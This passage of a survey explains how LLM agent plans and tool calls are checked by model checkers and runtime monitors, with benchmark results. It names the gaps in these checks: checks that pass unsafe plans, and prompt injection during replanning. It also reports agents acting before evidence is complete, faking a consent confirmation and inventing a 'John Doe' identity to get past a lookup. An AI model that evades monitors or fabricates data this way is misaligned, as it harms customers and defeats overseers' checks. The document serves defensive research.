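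The systems' agreement does not show that their decisions were correct. The tasks contained no attacks, so every blocked plan was meant to do something a legitimate user had asked for. CaMeLoT blocked 24 of the 75 and CaMeL blocked 26. The researchers had turned off the repair of rejected plans for this comparison, and repair might have made some of them acceptable.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote a safe plan of eight calls for an agent that handles security alerts. They also wrote seven rules and made one unsafe variant of the plan for each rule. One variant isolates a computer from the network before confirming that it is the right one, and another opens a ticket and never closes it. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants, and the baseline caught one. But the researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, and the baseline was a simplified CaMeL that tracked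 only untrusted values. The result shows that the checker can handle such rules, but not how often agents make these mistakes. In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote bad plans in response to leading requests, such as one to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT caught those plans too.

One of the seven rules is supposed to ensure human approval before drastic actions, but its formula tests only whether the plan has *requested* approval. The "safe" plan requests approval and isolates the computer on the next line, without checking the answer. Unless the approval tool itself halts the plan after a refusal, the agent would isolate the computer even if the human refused, and the checker would have accepted the plan.

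### What does the simplified model preserve?

The refund plan above does look at the answer. Call it plan 1, and let plan 2 be the same without the `if`, so that it pays even after a refusal. CaMeLoT can't tell the good plan from the bad one:

- If the rule is that the agent must have *requested* approval before paying, both plans pass.
- If the rule is that the supervisor must have *granted* approval, both plans fail. The model of plan 1 has replaced the condition with a free choice, so it includes a path on which the supervisor refuses and the agent pays anyway.

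That path can't occur when plan 1 runs. Like the simplified clock for rule 4, the model is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every real run and possibly some extra ones. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the formal condition, called simulation. Each starting state of the real system must correspond to a starting state of the model where the same facts hold. Whenever the real system can step to a new state, the model must be able to step from the corresponding state to one that corresponds to the new state. By induction, every real run then has a counterpart in the model, so anything true on all paths of the model is also true on all paths of the real system, which the paper states as a theorem.

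The implication doesn't hold in the other direction, and claims about "some path" behave in the opposite way:

| Claim | If it holds in the model | If it fails in the model |
|---|---|---|
| "On all paths" | It holds for the plan | It may be a false alarm |
| "On some path" | It may still fail for the plan | It fails for the plan |

**False alarms.** *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) notes that one must check a counterexample from such a model against the original system. Counterexample-guided refinement would correct a false alarm by refining the model, but CaMeLoT changes the plan instead. The researchers argue that a false alarm often adds only one round of repair, which is better than running a bad plan halfway. That is reasonable when another version of the plan would pass. Under the "granted" rule, though, *every* plan that pays after asking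 for approval fails, so the repairs would continue until the budget ran out or the privileged model removed the payment.

**"Some path" claims.** An optional part of CaMeLoT turns the user's request into formulas. In one example, a user wants the agent to look through recent transactions and change a password if anything looks suspicious. The formula is

AG(*call_get_most_recent_transactions* → EF *call_update_password*),

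which requires that a password change remains possible after the transactions have been read. Suppose the plan asks the quarantined model to answer "yes" or "no", and then changes the password only if the answer is "suspicious". The password will never change. But the model treats the condition as a free choice, so the formula is true and the plan passes. The check has established only that the call appears somewhere in the plan that the program's structure doesn't rule out.

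Six of the 20 cases in the researchers' test of this part use "some path" formulas. CaMeLoT gave the right verdict on both a correct plan and a faulty one in each case, but the *CaMeLoT* paper contains no warning about this limit.

**Loops.** A plan that pays each refund on a list and then closes the ticket has a loop that ends, because the list is finite. In the model, however, the loop may run forever, which makes AF(*call_close_ticket*) false. The usual remedy is a fairness assumption. NuSMV's *FAIRNESS declarations* name a condition that must be true infinitely often, and the checker ignores all paths where it isn't. Here the condition could be "the plan is outside the loop". This rules out runs that loop forever but keeps finished runs, which stay in their final state. The assumption is justified because ordinary code runs the loop, as long as each call inside it returns.

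*CaMeLoT* offers AF(*done*) as a standard rule for termination but mentions no fairness assumption. If the translation works as described, every plan with a loop would fail that rule. This error would block good plans without admitting bad ones. The security experiment doesn't test for this problem because its safe plan has no loop.

**Runs that stop early.** A guarantee about all paths requires a model that contains every real run, and CaMeLoT's model seems to leave some out. Its translation gives each ordinary statement exactly one successor, so no run in the model ends because a tool crashed. If the security agent opens a ticket and the isolation tool then fails, the ticket stays open, even though the checker had proved that the plan always resolves it. The same can happen if CaMeL denies a call halfway through a plan. Rules that only forbid things are unaffected, because stopping a run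 early can't add a forbidden call.

A finer model can separate plan 1 from plan 2. He and colleagues write plans as guarded transition systems, in which each branch keeps its condition, called a guard. For each state s of the plan, their verifier computes a formula Σ(s) that covers everything that could be true when the plan gets there. Following a branch adds its guard g, and a tool call adds the tool's postcondition. Before a call with precondition P, the verifier must prove

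Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.

In plan 1, Σ(s) allows the replies "approved" and "refused", and g leaves only "approved", so the precondition of the payment follows. Plan 2 has no guard, so the proof fails. For rules about order, the verifier keeps a log of past calls and checks the rules wherever the plan can end. It passes all these proof tasks to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. The extra precision requires someone to write a correct contract for every tool, and Dafny may fail to reach a verdict.

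### Checking a developer's workflow graph

In many products, a developer plans the task in advance as a graph of steps, and the language model only does the work inside a step or chooses a branch. Because the graph exists before deployment, checking it once can cover all later runs. Few platforms make much use of this. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) compared ten platforms and found that four had no checks before deployment. None of the ten covered all three of data formats, expected behaviour and coordination between agents.

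Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built *Agentproof*, a tool that reads the graph from the program itself. It supports four frameworks that store their workflows differently. LangGraph has explicit nodes and edges, CrewAI has a list of tasks, AutoGen has a speaking order for its agents, and Google ADK nests agents inside one another. Agentproof converts all of these into one kind of graph, where each node has a type such as "tool", "language model" or "human".

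It found every node and edge in 27 small test cases but was less reliable at identifying types. In LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the name, so it would count a step called `ask_approval` as a language-model step.

Six checks then examine the graph's structure for problems such as steps with no way forward and steps from which no exit is reachable. In one workflow for sorting email, a developer had added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but hadn't connected it to the step that sends them, so those replies would silently go unsent. Testing would reveal this only if it included a normal-priority email.

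Agentproof has an optional check for paths that avoid human review. It deletes all human steps from the graph and searches for a path from the start to a sensitive tool. If `pay_refund` is still reachable, some path bypasses the supervisor. Like CaMeLoT's rule, this check can show only that approval is requested before payment, not that it is granted.

Agentproof has a small language with seven forms for writing other rules about order. It compiles each rule into an automaton and explores all pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. With |V| nodes and |Q| automaton states, there are at most |V| × |Q| pairs, so the search is fast. If it reaches a pair that breaks the rule, it returns the path.

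The form `a -> F b` looks like "every a is eventually followed by b", but the automaton means something else. For approvals and payments, it is:

| Current state | After an approval | After a payment | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | waiting | idle | idle |
| waiting | violated | idle | waiting |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The rule fails only if a second approval arrives before the payment. A workflow that gets one approval and then exits without paying ends in the "waiting" state, which doesn't count as a violation. The automaton therefore doesn't enforce rule 3.

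A more worrying problem is that the sample policy meant to ensure software deployments have approval, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires the approval *after* the deployment. Because of how the automaton works, a single deployment also passes if nobody ever approves it. The natural formula would be ¬deploy U approve, but the language has neither a negated "until" nor operators about the past. Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their policies fit the seven forms. They acknowledge that the same team wrote the policies and the forms, and the deployment rule suggests that fitting a policy to a form sometimes changed its meaning.

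The team tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural defects, including two with dead ends and one whose agents would brainstorm forever. Ten had no human step, though this may not matter in some of them because the stakes were so low. Xavier and colleagues stress that they included typical defects on purpose, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are in practice. The static check also found one missing human review that ten random runs of the workflow had not revealed.

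Agentproof ignores the conditions on edges, so its graph is also an over-approximation and the earlier table applies. If it finds no path out of the brainstorming loop, there is none, because the graph contains every path in the real workflow. But an exit it reports as reachable may not be, since the conditions might block every path to it. A reported bypass around human review may likewise be a false alarm, and the researchers have not measured how often that happens.

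Flandre and colleagues check workflows against twelve structural rules that they wrote. One requires that a user can still reach the appeals process after a penalty. On Wikipedia, for instance, a ban that stopped a user from writing on any page would also stop them from appealing. Their program gave the expected result on all 48 workflows tested, half of which had deliberate flaws, and on 168 variants with the same logic in a different layout. Since the flaws were violations of the same twelve rules, the perfect score mainly shows that the program implements its rules correctly.

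### Correct verdicts from wrong models

CaMeLoT and Agentproof build their models with fixed translation programs, but a language model has to translate plans written in ordinary English. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. For each plan, the language model wrote a Kripke structure (a set of states, the facts true in each, and the permitted steps between them) and a formula of the form F *goal*. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached its goal, and the researchers compared the result with the benchmark's label.

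| Model | Method | F1 score | No verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Writes a model for NuSMV | 96.3% | 6.9% | 47 s |
| GPT-5 | Judges the plan directly | 99.65% | 0% | 15 s |
| GPT-4o | Writes a model for NuSMV | 51.5% | 34.6% | 16 s |
| GPT-4o | Judges the plan directly | 80.0% | 0% | 8 s |

(F1 combines the share of plans called valid that really were valid with the share of valid plans that the method recognised.)

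The F1 of 96.3% leaves out the plans for which GPT-5's output couldn't be parsed. Accuracy was 95.9% on the plans with a verdict, but falls to about 89% if the unparsed ones count as errors. On this task, adding the model checker made GPT-5's answers slower and less accurate. Its possible advantage is that people can inspect the formal model and the proof.

That advantage depends on whether the model describes the plan accurately. Agreement with the labels is poor evidence of this, because each label is only a yes or no, which a wrong model can easily match. Suppose GPT-5 translates a valid refund plan but leaves out the rule that a payment requires approval. NuSMV finds that the plan reaches its goal, which matches the label "valid", so the error goes unnoticed. A plan that skips the approval would also pass under this model. If a plan is invalid, any translation mistake that blocks the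 goal gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5 can also nearly always tell directly whether a plan is valid, so it might write a model that fits the answer it already has.

Ramani and colleagues found models that passed verification but didn't fully reflect what the plan was meant to do, though they don't report how many. A stricter test would compare the facts in the model after every action with those in a trusted simulation of the same plan.

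### Plans that change after each result

A plan that was correct at the start may not stay useful. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to agents that plan before they act, gives reasons such as a network error, an unexpected reply, or an early result that undermines the later steps. It recommends adding a replanning step after each call, where a language model reviews the original plan and decides whether to continue, write a new plan or finish. According to Dantas and colleagues, most agents plan dynamically, and none of the 38 studies in their survey provides guarantees for such plans before execution.

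Replanning also weakens the protection against prompt injection. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan without reading untrusted text. If it reads a tool's result to revise the plan, an attacker's instructions in that result can influence the revision. The checker would then reject a harmful plan only if it broke a rule.

The check on a new plan has to start from what has already happened, including earlier payments and tickets that are still open. Suppose the refund agent has paid order 12, lost the reply, and now writes a new plan that pays order 12 once. Checked on its own, this plan satisfies rule 2 despite the earlier payment. Similarly, if the security agent opens a ticket and then replans, a new plan that leaves out the ticket trivially satisfies "whenever the plan opens a ticket, it later resolves it". The runtime can supply the earlier events by setting the model's history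 variables from the real trace.

A revised plan doesn't always need a full recheck. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), the agent reconsiders the rest of its plan after every call. It may carry out the next step, insert supporting calls before it, or stop. For example, an agent that has fetched the weather for Paris and now needs it for Nice can insert a call that looks up the coordinates of Nice. If calls only ever add facts, and later steps only need certain facts to be present, the inserted calls can't invalidate the rest of the plan, so the checker needs to examine only those calls.

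This shortcut doesn't work with the refund shop's rules. Rule 2 depends on there being no earlier payment, so an inserted payment would make a later one break the rule. Logging in a second customer would replace the first in *logged_in*, and under rule 4 even an otherwise harmless extra call uses up time. After any such change, the checker has to recheck the whole remaining plan.

A recheck can also catch more problems when the new plan covers more steps. If the agent only ever commits to its next call, the recheck is no better than a precondition. Requiring every new plan to continue to an acceptable end, such as a payment or a handover to a person, lets the checker detect, before the agent asks for approval, that the plan has no way to complete an approved refund.

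Dantas and colleagues suggest incremental checks and templates verified in advance. The system of He and colleagues already uses something like these templates. It writes and checks a new plan at each turn of the conversation, building each one from verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans. Planning at every turn is expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average airline task cost $0.80, while an agent without any safeguards cost $0.32.

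Verified plans alone prevented few violations. On the airline tasks, adding verification reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. With sub-plans as well, there were 12 and 22. Almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification at that stage, so most of its 12 violations probably occurred because the language model carrying out the plan departed from it. In this system, unlike in CaMeL, the plan is only guidance for that model. Violations fell to zero when He and colleagues added a monitor that checked each call before it ran.

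## How are ordering rules enforced while an agent acts?

When the refund agent proposes a call, the monitor has to allow or refuse it based only on the calls so far. This is enough to enforce some rules, but refusing calls cannot prevent violations of others.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor's verdict on an unfinished trace is "true", "false" or "inconclusive". *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) calls a trace with the verdict "false" a bad prefix and one with the verdict "true" a good prefix.

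One of their examples forbids a program to do something before it has called its start-up function. This has the same form as "authenticate first", or ¬read U auth. The monitor for it is a small machine:

| Current verdict | After a successful login | After a read | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| inconclusive | true | false | inconclusive |
| true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false |

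Bauer and his co-authors show how to build such a machine, with as few states as possible, for any formula of linear temporal logic. The machine gives its verdict at the earliest event that determines it. To block calls, the runtime uses the machine to check each one before executing it. If a proposed `read_order` would make the verdict false, the runtime refuses the call, so the bad prefix never occurs.

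Like rule 3, the rule that the agent eventually resolves every ticket it opens, G(open → F resolved), stays inconclusive throughout a run. At any point, the agent could still resolve all its open tickets, or it could open another and never resolve it. The smallest monitor for this rule therefore has one state, which always outputs "inconclusive".

When the run ends, the rule is either true or false. Some monitors therefore split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", according to what the verdict would be if the run ended now. While a ticket is open, the verdict is "presumably false". That is a good reason to stop the agent from closing the conversation, but it doesn't identify a tool call to block.

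An "eventually" rule can fail earlier when it conflicts with another rule. Suppose the agent must also never resolve an archived ticket, and archiving is permanent. If the shop archives an open ticket, the agent can no longer satisfy both rules, even though each is still inconclusive on its own. A monitor for the combined rule would report this violation at once, but separate monitors for the two rules would not.

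### What can a monitor achieve by stopping the run?

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of a run and terminates the run when it is about to break a rule. The monitor sees one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow an unacceptable beginning even if later steps could repair it. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all these conditions are safety properties, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

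In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can block every action by the provider except delivering the service, but the provider may do nothing. The refund agent could likewise end the conversation after an approval.

Even some safety properties can't be enforced. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, but the customer keeps waiting even if the runtime stops the agent. A limit of 60 *steps* is enforceable, since a stopped agent takes no more steps. Rule 4 is also enforceable, even though it mentions 24 hours, because it forbids late payments and the runtime can refuse them.

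Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. They required that everything the outside world sees obeys the rule, and that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. They proved that such monitors can enforce safety properties, some liveness properties, and some properties that combine the two.

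Suppose every payment must be followed by an entry in the shop's accounts. A monitor can hold each payment until the agent tries to write the entry, then release both. If the agent never tries, the payment doesn't go through. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to let the payment through with no guarantee that the entry will follow.

Ligatti and colleagues model a run as a list of actions without their results, but a language-model agent reads each result before choosing its next call. If the runtime holds back a payment, it therefore has to return something to the agent in the meantime, such as a message that the payment is queued. Reporting a success would be false, and the agent might pass the false report on to the customer.

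The countdown described earlier also inserts an action when it reaches zero, by handing an approved refund to a person. This lets it enforce a deadline in minutes, which stopping the agent could not do.

A monitor can also just raise an alert. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies this to a demonstration program in which a main agent answers questions about the weather and passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. One rule requires the greeting agent's first tool call to say hello and its second to return control. Ten test runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles raised no alerts, but some of another ten did when a small Llama 3.2 model served as the greeting and farewell agents. These alerts are useful for testing whether an agent still follows the rules after a change of model, but they come too late to prevent an irreversible payment.

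### How often do agents act too early?

A monitor would add little if agents reliably checked the facts before acting. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether they do with SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In a typical case, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent must establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and what the amount is. Looking up a different charge of the same amount doesn't count. A program checks the log and fails even a correct refund if the agent paid before it had the evidence.

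The researchers ran five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop). The table shows each model's results in the harness associated with its own family. The first column of figures covers a separate task in which the model only had to judge whether a described action should go ahead. The other two columns cover cases that call for exactly one action.

| Model and harness | Judged a described action correctly | Completed a one-action case correctly | Acted before the evidence was complete, among runs with an action |
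|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

Across the ten combinations, agents acted too early between 37.0% and 66.9% of the time. When they waited for the evidence, they acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine combinations and 83% of the time in the tenth.

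In a further experiment on 43 cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. The three agents still acted in about half of the runs. They acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The unverified claim seems to have made them more cautious than the missing record alone did.

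The agents had to work out for themselves what evidence the benchmark required, so the figures don't show how often agents break a rule they have been given. A monitor can stop an agent from acting before the evidence is complete, but only if someone has written the requirement down. Blocking doesn't help when an agent gives up before finishing the necessary checks, which happened in 22% to 63% of runs where the right decision was not to act.

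### From a rule to a replacement call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for enforcing rules on agents. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For the refund agent, a call to `pay_refund` could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount exceeds €100 and, if so, asks the user to confirm. Another possible response is to make the agent re-examine what it has done.

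This format suits rules about one call at a time. Rule 1 also needs to know who has logged in, so a condition can express it only if something supplies that history. Kamath and colleagues add that the rules can't refer to the data that tools store. Their own system, Agent-C, has a language with operators such as "before" and "after", and it keeps the history itself. In the names used for the refund agent, their rule for the Sofia Li case looks roughly like this:

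```
before(
  read_order(order=o), True,
  f: authenticate(email=.*),
  output(f) != "failed" && state(owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the restricted call, and True means that the rule applies to every such call. The second names the call that must have come earlier, with any email address. The last requires that the login succeeded and that the customer who logged in owns the order. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic:

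for every position t with a call `read_order`(o), there is an earlier position t′ with a call `authenticate` such that output(t′) ≠ "failed" and output(t′) = *owner*(o) at time t.

Suppose the agent starts by trying to read order 12, which belongs to C7.

1. Agent-C looks up the owner of order 12 and gets C7.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace, which now has `read_order`(12) at position 0.
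3. It asks Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, whether any complete trace starts this way and obeys the rule. There is no position before 0, so no solution exists.
4. Agent-C discards the call, and the language model generates another. Suppose it chooses `authenticate` with the address the customer gave. The rule doesn't restrict this call, so Z3 finds a solution, and the call runs and returns C7.
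5. The agent proposes `read_order`(12) again, now at position 1. The login at position 0 satisfies the rule, so the call runs. If C9 had logged in instead, Agent-C would still reject it.

Step 3 checks whether the trace has become a bad prefix. Agent-C runs a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so a query that exceeds the two-minute limit also blocks the call.

To get a replacement from an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the text to where the tool's name began and let the model continue differently. Commercial services don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request a whole new response. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks compliantly with rewinding and 36.5% with new requests. Rewinding also used 40% less output text. If every attempt fails, Agent-C makes a harmless call that puts an error message into the model's next prompt.

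An "after" rule sets an obligation about the future, such as requiring the agent to close every file it opens. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C uses Z3 to check whether the trace may end there. If it may not, Agent-C marks the ending as an error. The theorem that finished runs obey every rule covers only runs that end normally, so an agent can still leave a file open.

### What does 100% conformance assume?

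In 2025, Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They define utility as the share of tasks that the agent completed while obeying the policy.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
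| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The Agent-C evaluation also included 17 specially written retail tasks with a malicious customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

The gains in utility are small, less than one task out of 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks. Without Agent-C, 30% of that model's airline runs broke a rule, so most of the runs that Agent-C kept from breaking a rule seem to have ended without completing the task.

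Agent-C did better than AgentSpec in most of the comparisons, which used open-weight models. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, Agent-C had 100% conformance and 53.3% utility, compared with 84.1% and 37.4% for AgentSpec. On airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility (38.7% against 35.8%), but 21% of its runs broke the policy. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, so an expert in AgentSpec might have got better results with it.

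The 100% figure is nearly guaranteed by design, because Agent-C blocks every call that would break its rules, so it depends on whether those rules and the data they use are right. Tool developers supply the functions that look up facts such as an order's owner, and a faulty function would let forbidden calls through. Agent-C also relies on no other process changing the stored data. Otherwise, two agents could each pass the check and both refund order 12.

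Confirmation is also a weak point. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent before certain actions, so the researchers gave the agent a tool, `action_confirmed`, to record that consent. If the language model calls the tool without asking the customer, the trace contains a confirmation that never happened, and the rule is still satisfied.

The login rule has a similar gap. It accepts any email address that leads to the right account, whether the customer supplied the address or the model made it up.

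### Warn, block or stop?

AgentLTL, built by Elkoussy and Perez, blocks calls and also measures how much of a procedure a run followed. Its rules can quantify over values in the trace. For example, a rule might require the owner of every order the agent reads to have logged in first. If the agent reads orders 12 and 15, AgentLTL checks a separate copy of the rule for each order. Another quantified rule requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output. This catches answers from memory, but a refusal that contains none of these items passes automatically.

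Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If the shop gives rules 1 and 2 a weight of 3 each and rules 3 and 4 a weight of 2 each, an agent that pays one refund twice but breaks no other rule scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The score may be enough for comparing agents, but a shop that wants to prevent double payments needs to block the second payment.

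AgentLTL can compute the score offline from a completed trace, and this would also work for recorded attacks. During a run, it adds each proposed call to the trace and checks only the rules that an unfinished trace can violate.

In 2026, Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools did integer arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so the models couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge. In the first setting, nothing intervened. In the second, "block-and-warn", AgentLTL blocked a violating call and explained why, but let it through if the agent repeated it with the same arguments. In the third, AgentLTL ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The average compliance scores were:

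| Model | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered the scores of the other two, which had done best unaided. The paper's text calls forced termination the worst setting for four models, but the scores show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

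Stopping a run can't break a safety rule, but it can lower the compliance score, because the score also covers calls the agent is supposed to make. A run that ends early never makes the required calls that remain. In a real shop, stopping early could also leave a refund half finished.

Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so the warning was usually enough. But a rule that allows a blocked call on the second attempt isn't suitable for `pay_refund`. Block-and-warn also improved compliance but raised the share of correct answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

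Without intervention, all seven models did worst on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order, a failure that a test of the answers alone would miss. The wrong order is harmless in an arithmetic exercise, but it would matter a great deal to a shop if an agent paid before asking for approval.

The score can also be used to train an agent. After Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based mainly on compliance, its average score on the benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. They tried this on only one small model. Such training could reduce how often a monitor has to intervene, but it doesn't guarantee that the next call will follow the rules.

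### Does blocking bad calls produce safe, completed tasks?

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happens after a monitor steps in. Their main measure is the safe success rate, the share of runs that complete the task without any violation. For n runs,

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),

where Rᵢ is 1 if run i completed the task and Vᵢ is 1 if it contained a violation.

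These experiments used the same τ-bench tasks as the Agent-C experiments, with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A single instance of the model planned the next step and proposed a call, then acted as the verifier under different instructions. If the verifier rejected the call, the model could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the last proposed call ran anyway.

The verifier stopped up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, a figure reached by GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Yet few runs were both safe and successful:

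| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

A version whose verifier didn't have the policy in its instructions reached a safe success rate of 5.3% for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the only one above 5% in the study.

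Safe success was no higher without the verifier, so the verifier didn't cause these low rates. Rejections also did little to stop agents from finishing. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in runs with a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% in runs with neither. The "tax" in the title was mainly computation, as the arrangement used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

Allowing the third rejected proposal to execute also made little difference. Only 28 runs reached that point, and one of them completed its task.

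Most of the problems came from invented identities. In one retail run without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give personal details and asked for another way to prove their identity. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the benchmark counted the task as complete. According to Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers or other data in 93.7% of its retail runs.

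The verifier would probably not have stopped that call. It had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, because an agent can't confirm an identity without searching for it. This may explain why almost every successful run still contained a violation even though the verifier stopped 94% of the proposals that counted as non-compliant.

Agent-C's utility measures nearly the same thing as safe success, but the results look very different. Small models alone can't explain this, because Agent-C also worked well with Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model in *The Verifier Tax*. The two studies differ in several other ways:

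| | Sah and colleagues | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What checks a call | The same small model that proposed it | A solver, using facts from the database |
| After repeated rejections | The third rejected proposal runs | No rejected call ever runs |
| What counts as a violation | Missing authentication or consent, or any invented data | A breach of the encoded policy |
| Who plays the customer | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
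| Safe, completed retail tasks, without and with checks | 0.0% and 0.6% (GPT-OSS-20B) | 11.3% and 42.1% (Qwen3-8B) |

The definition of a violation probably matters most. If nearly every run of GPT-OSS-20B contains invented data, nearly every success counts as unsafe, however well the verifier catches other mistakes. Agent-C's login rule would catch an invented identity only if that identity didn't match the order's owner. Running both kinds of check on the same models, with the same simulated customer and the same definition of a violation, would show how much of the gap comes from the solver.

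Other results suggest that agents can still succeed when calls are blocked. ContrAgent completed 90% of the permitted tasks on SOPBench, almost as many as an agent without a procedure. The agents in SafeActBench usually acted correctly once they had the evidence, so a more capable model may well recover from a blocked call by finishing its checks. The SafeActBench result supports this only indirectly, because the agents that waited for the evidence may have had easier cases.

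Sah and colleagues propose closing the gap with a program that rejects any identifier without a source earlier in the session. For the refund agent, the email address passed to `authenticate` would have to appear in one of the customer's messages. This rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it before the call. In the John Doe case, the agent would have had to ask the customer again. If the customer still declined, leaving the task unfinished would be correct, but it would count as a failure in the safe success rate.

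## What does probabilistic model checking add?

TLC showed that the refund agent can pay twice after a lost reply, but not how often this would happen. A shop might accept one double payment in a million refunds, but one in thirty would be a serious problem. Probabilistic model checking calculates these rates from a model in which each step has a probability.

### Markov chains, decision processes and PCTL

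A Markov chain has a finite set of states, an initial state and a function P, where P(s, s′) is the probability that the system moves from state s to state s′ in one step. The probabilities of all the steps out of a state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

The shop can write its limit in PCTL, the logic of probabilities mentioned earlier, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in 1994. The formula

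P≤0.01[F *double_paid*]

is true if the probability of ever reaching a double payment is at most 1%. A model checker can also return the probability itself, a query written P=?[F *double_paid*]. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies queries of this kind to the harmful outputs of language models.

To answer the query, the checker solves a set of equations. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching the target from state s. Then x(s) is 1 in target states, 0 in states that can't reach the target, and in all other states

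x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where the sum covers every next state s′.

A Markov decision process adds choices by offering one or more actions in each state. Each action has its own probabilities for the next state, but the model doesn't assign probabilities to the actions themselves. A query therefore returns the highest or lowest probability of an outcome over all ways of choosing actions, written Pmax and Pmin. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models agents as Markov decision processes because this separates the agent's choices from the random results of its tools.

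### How often does the refund agent pay twice?

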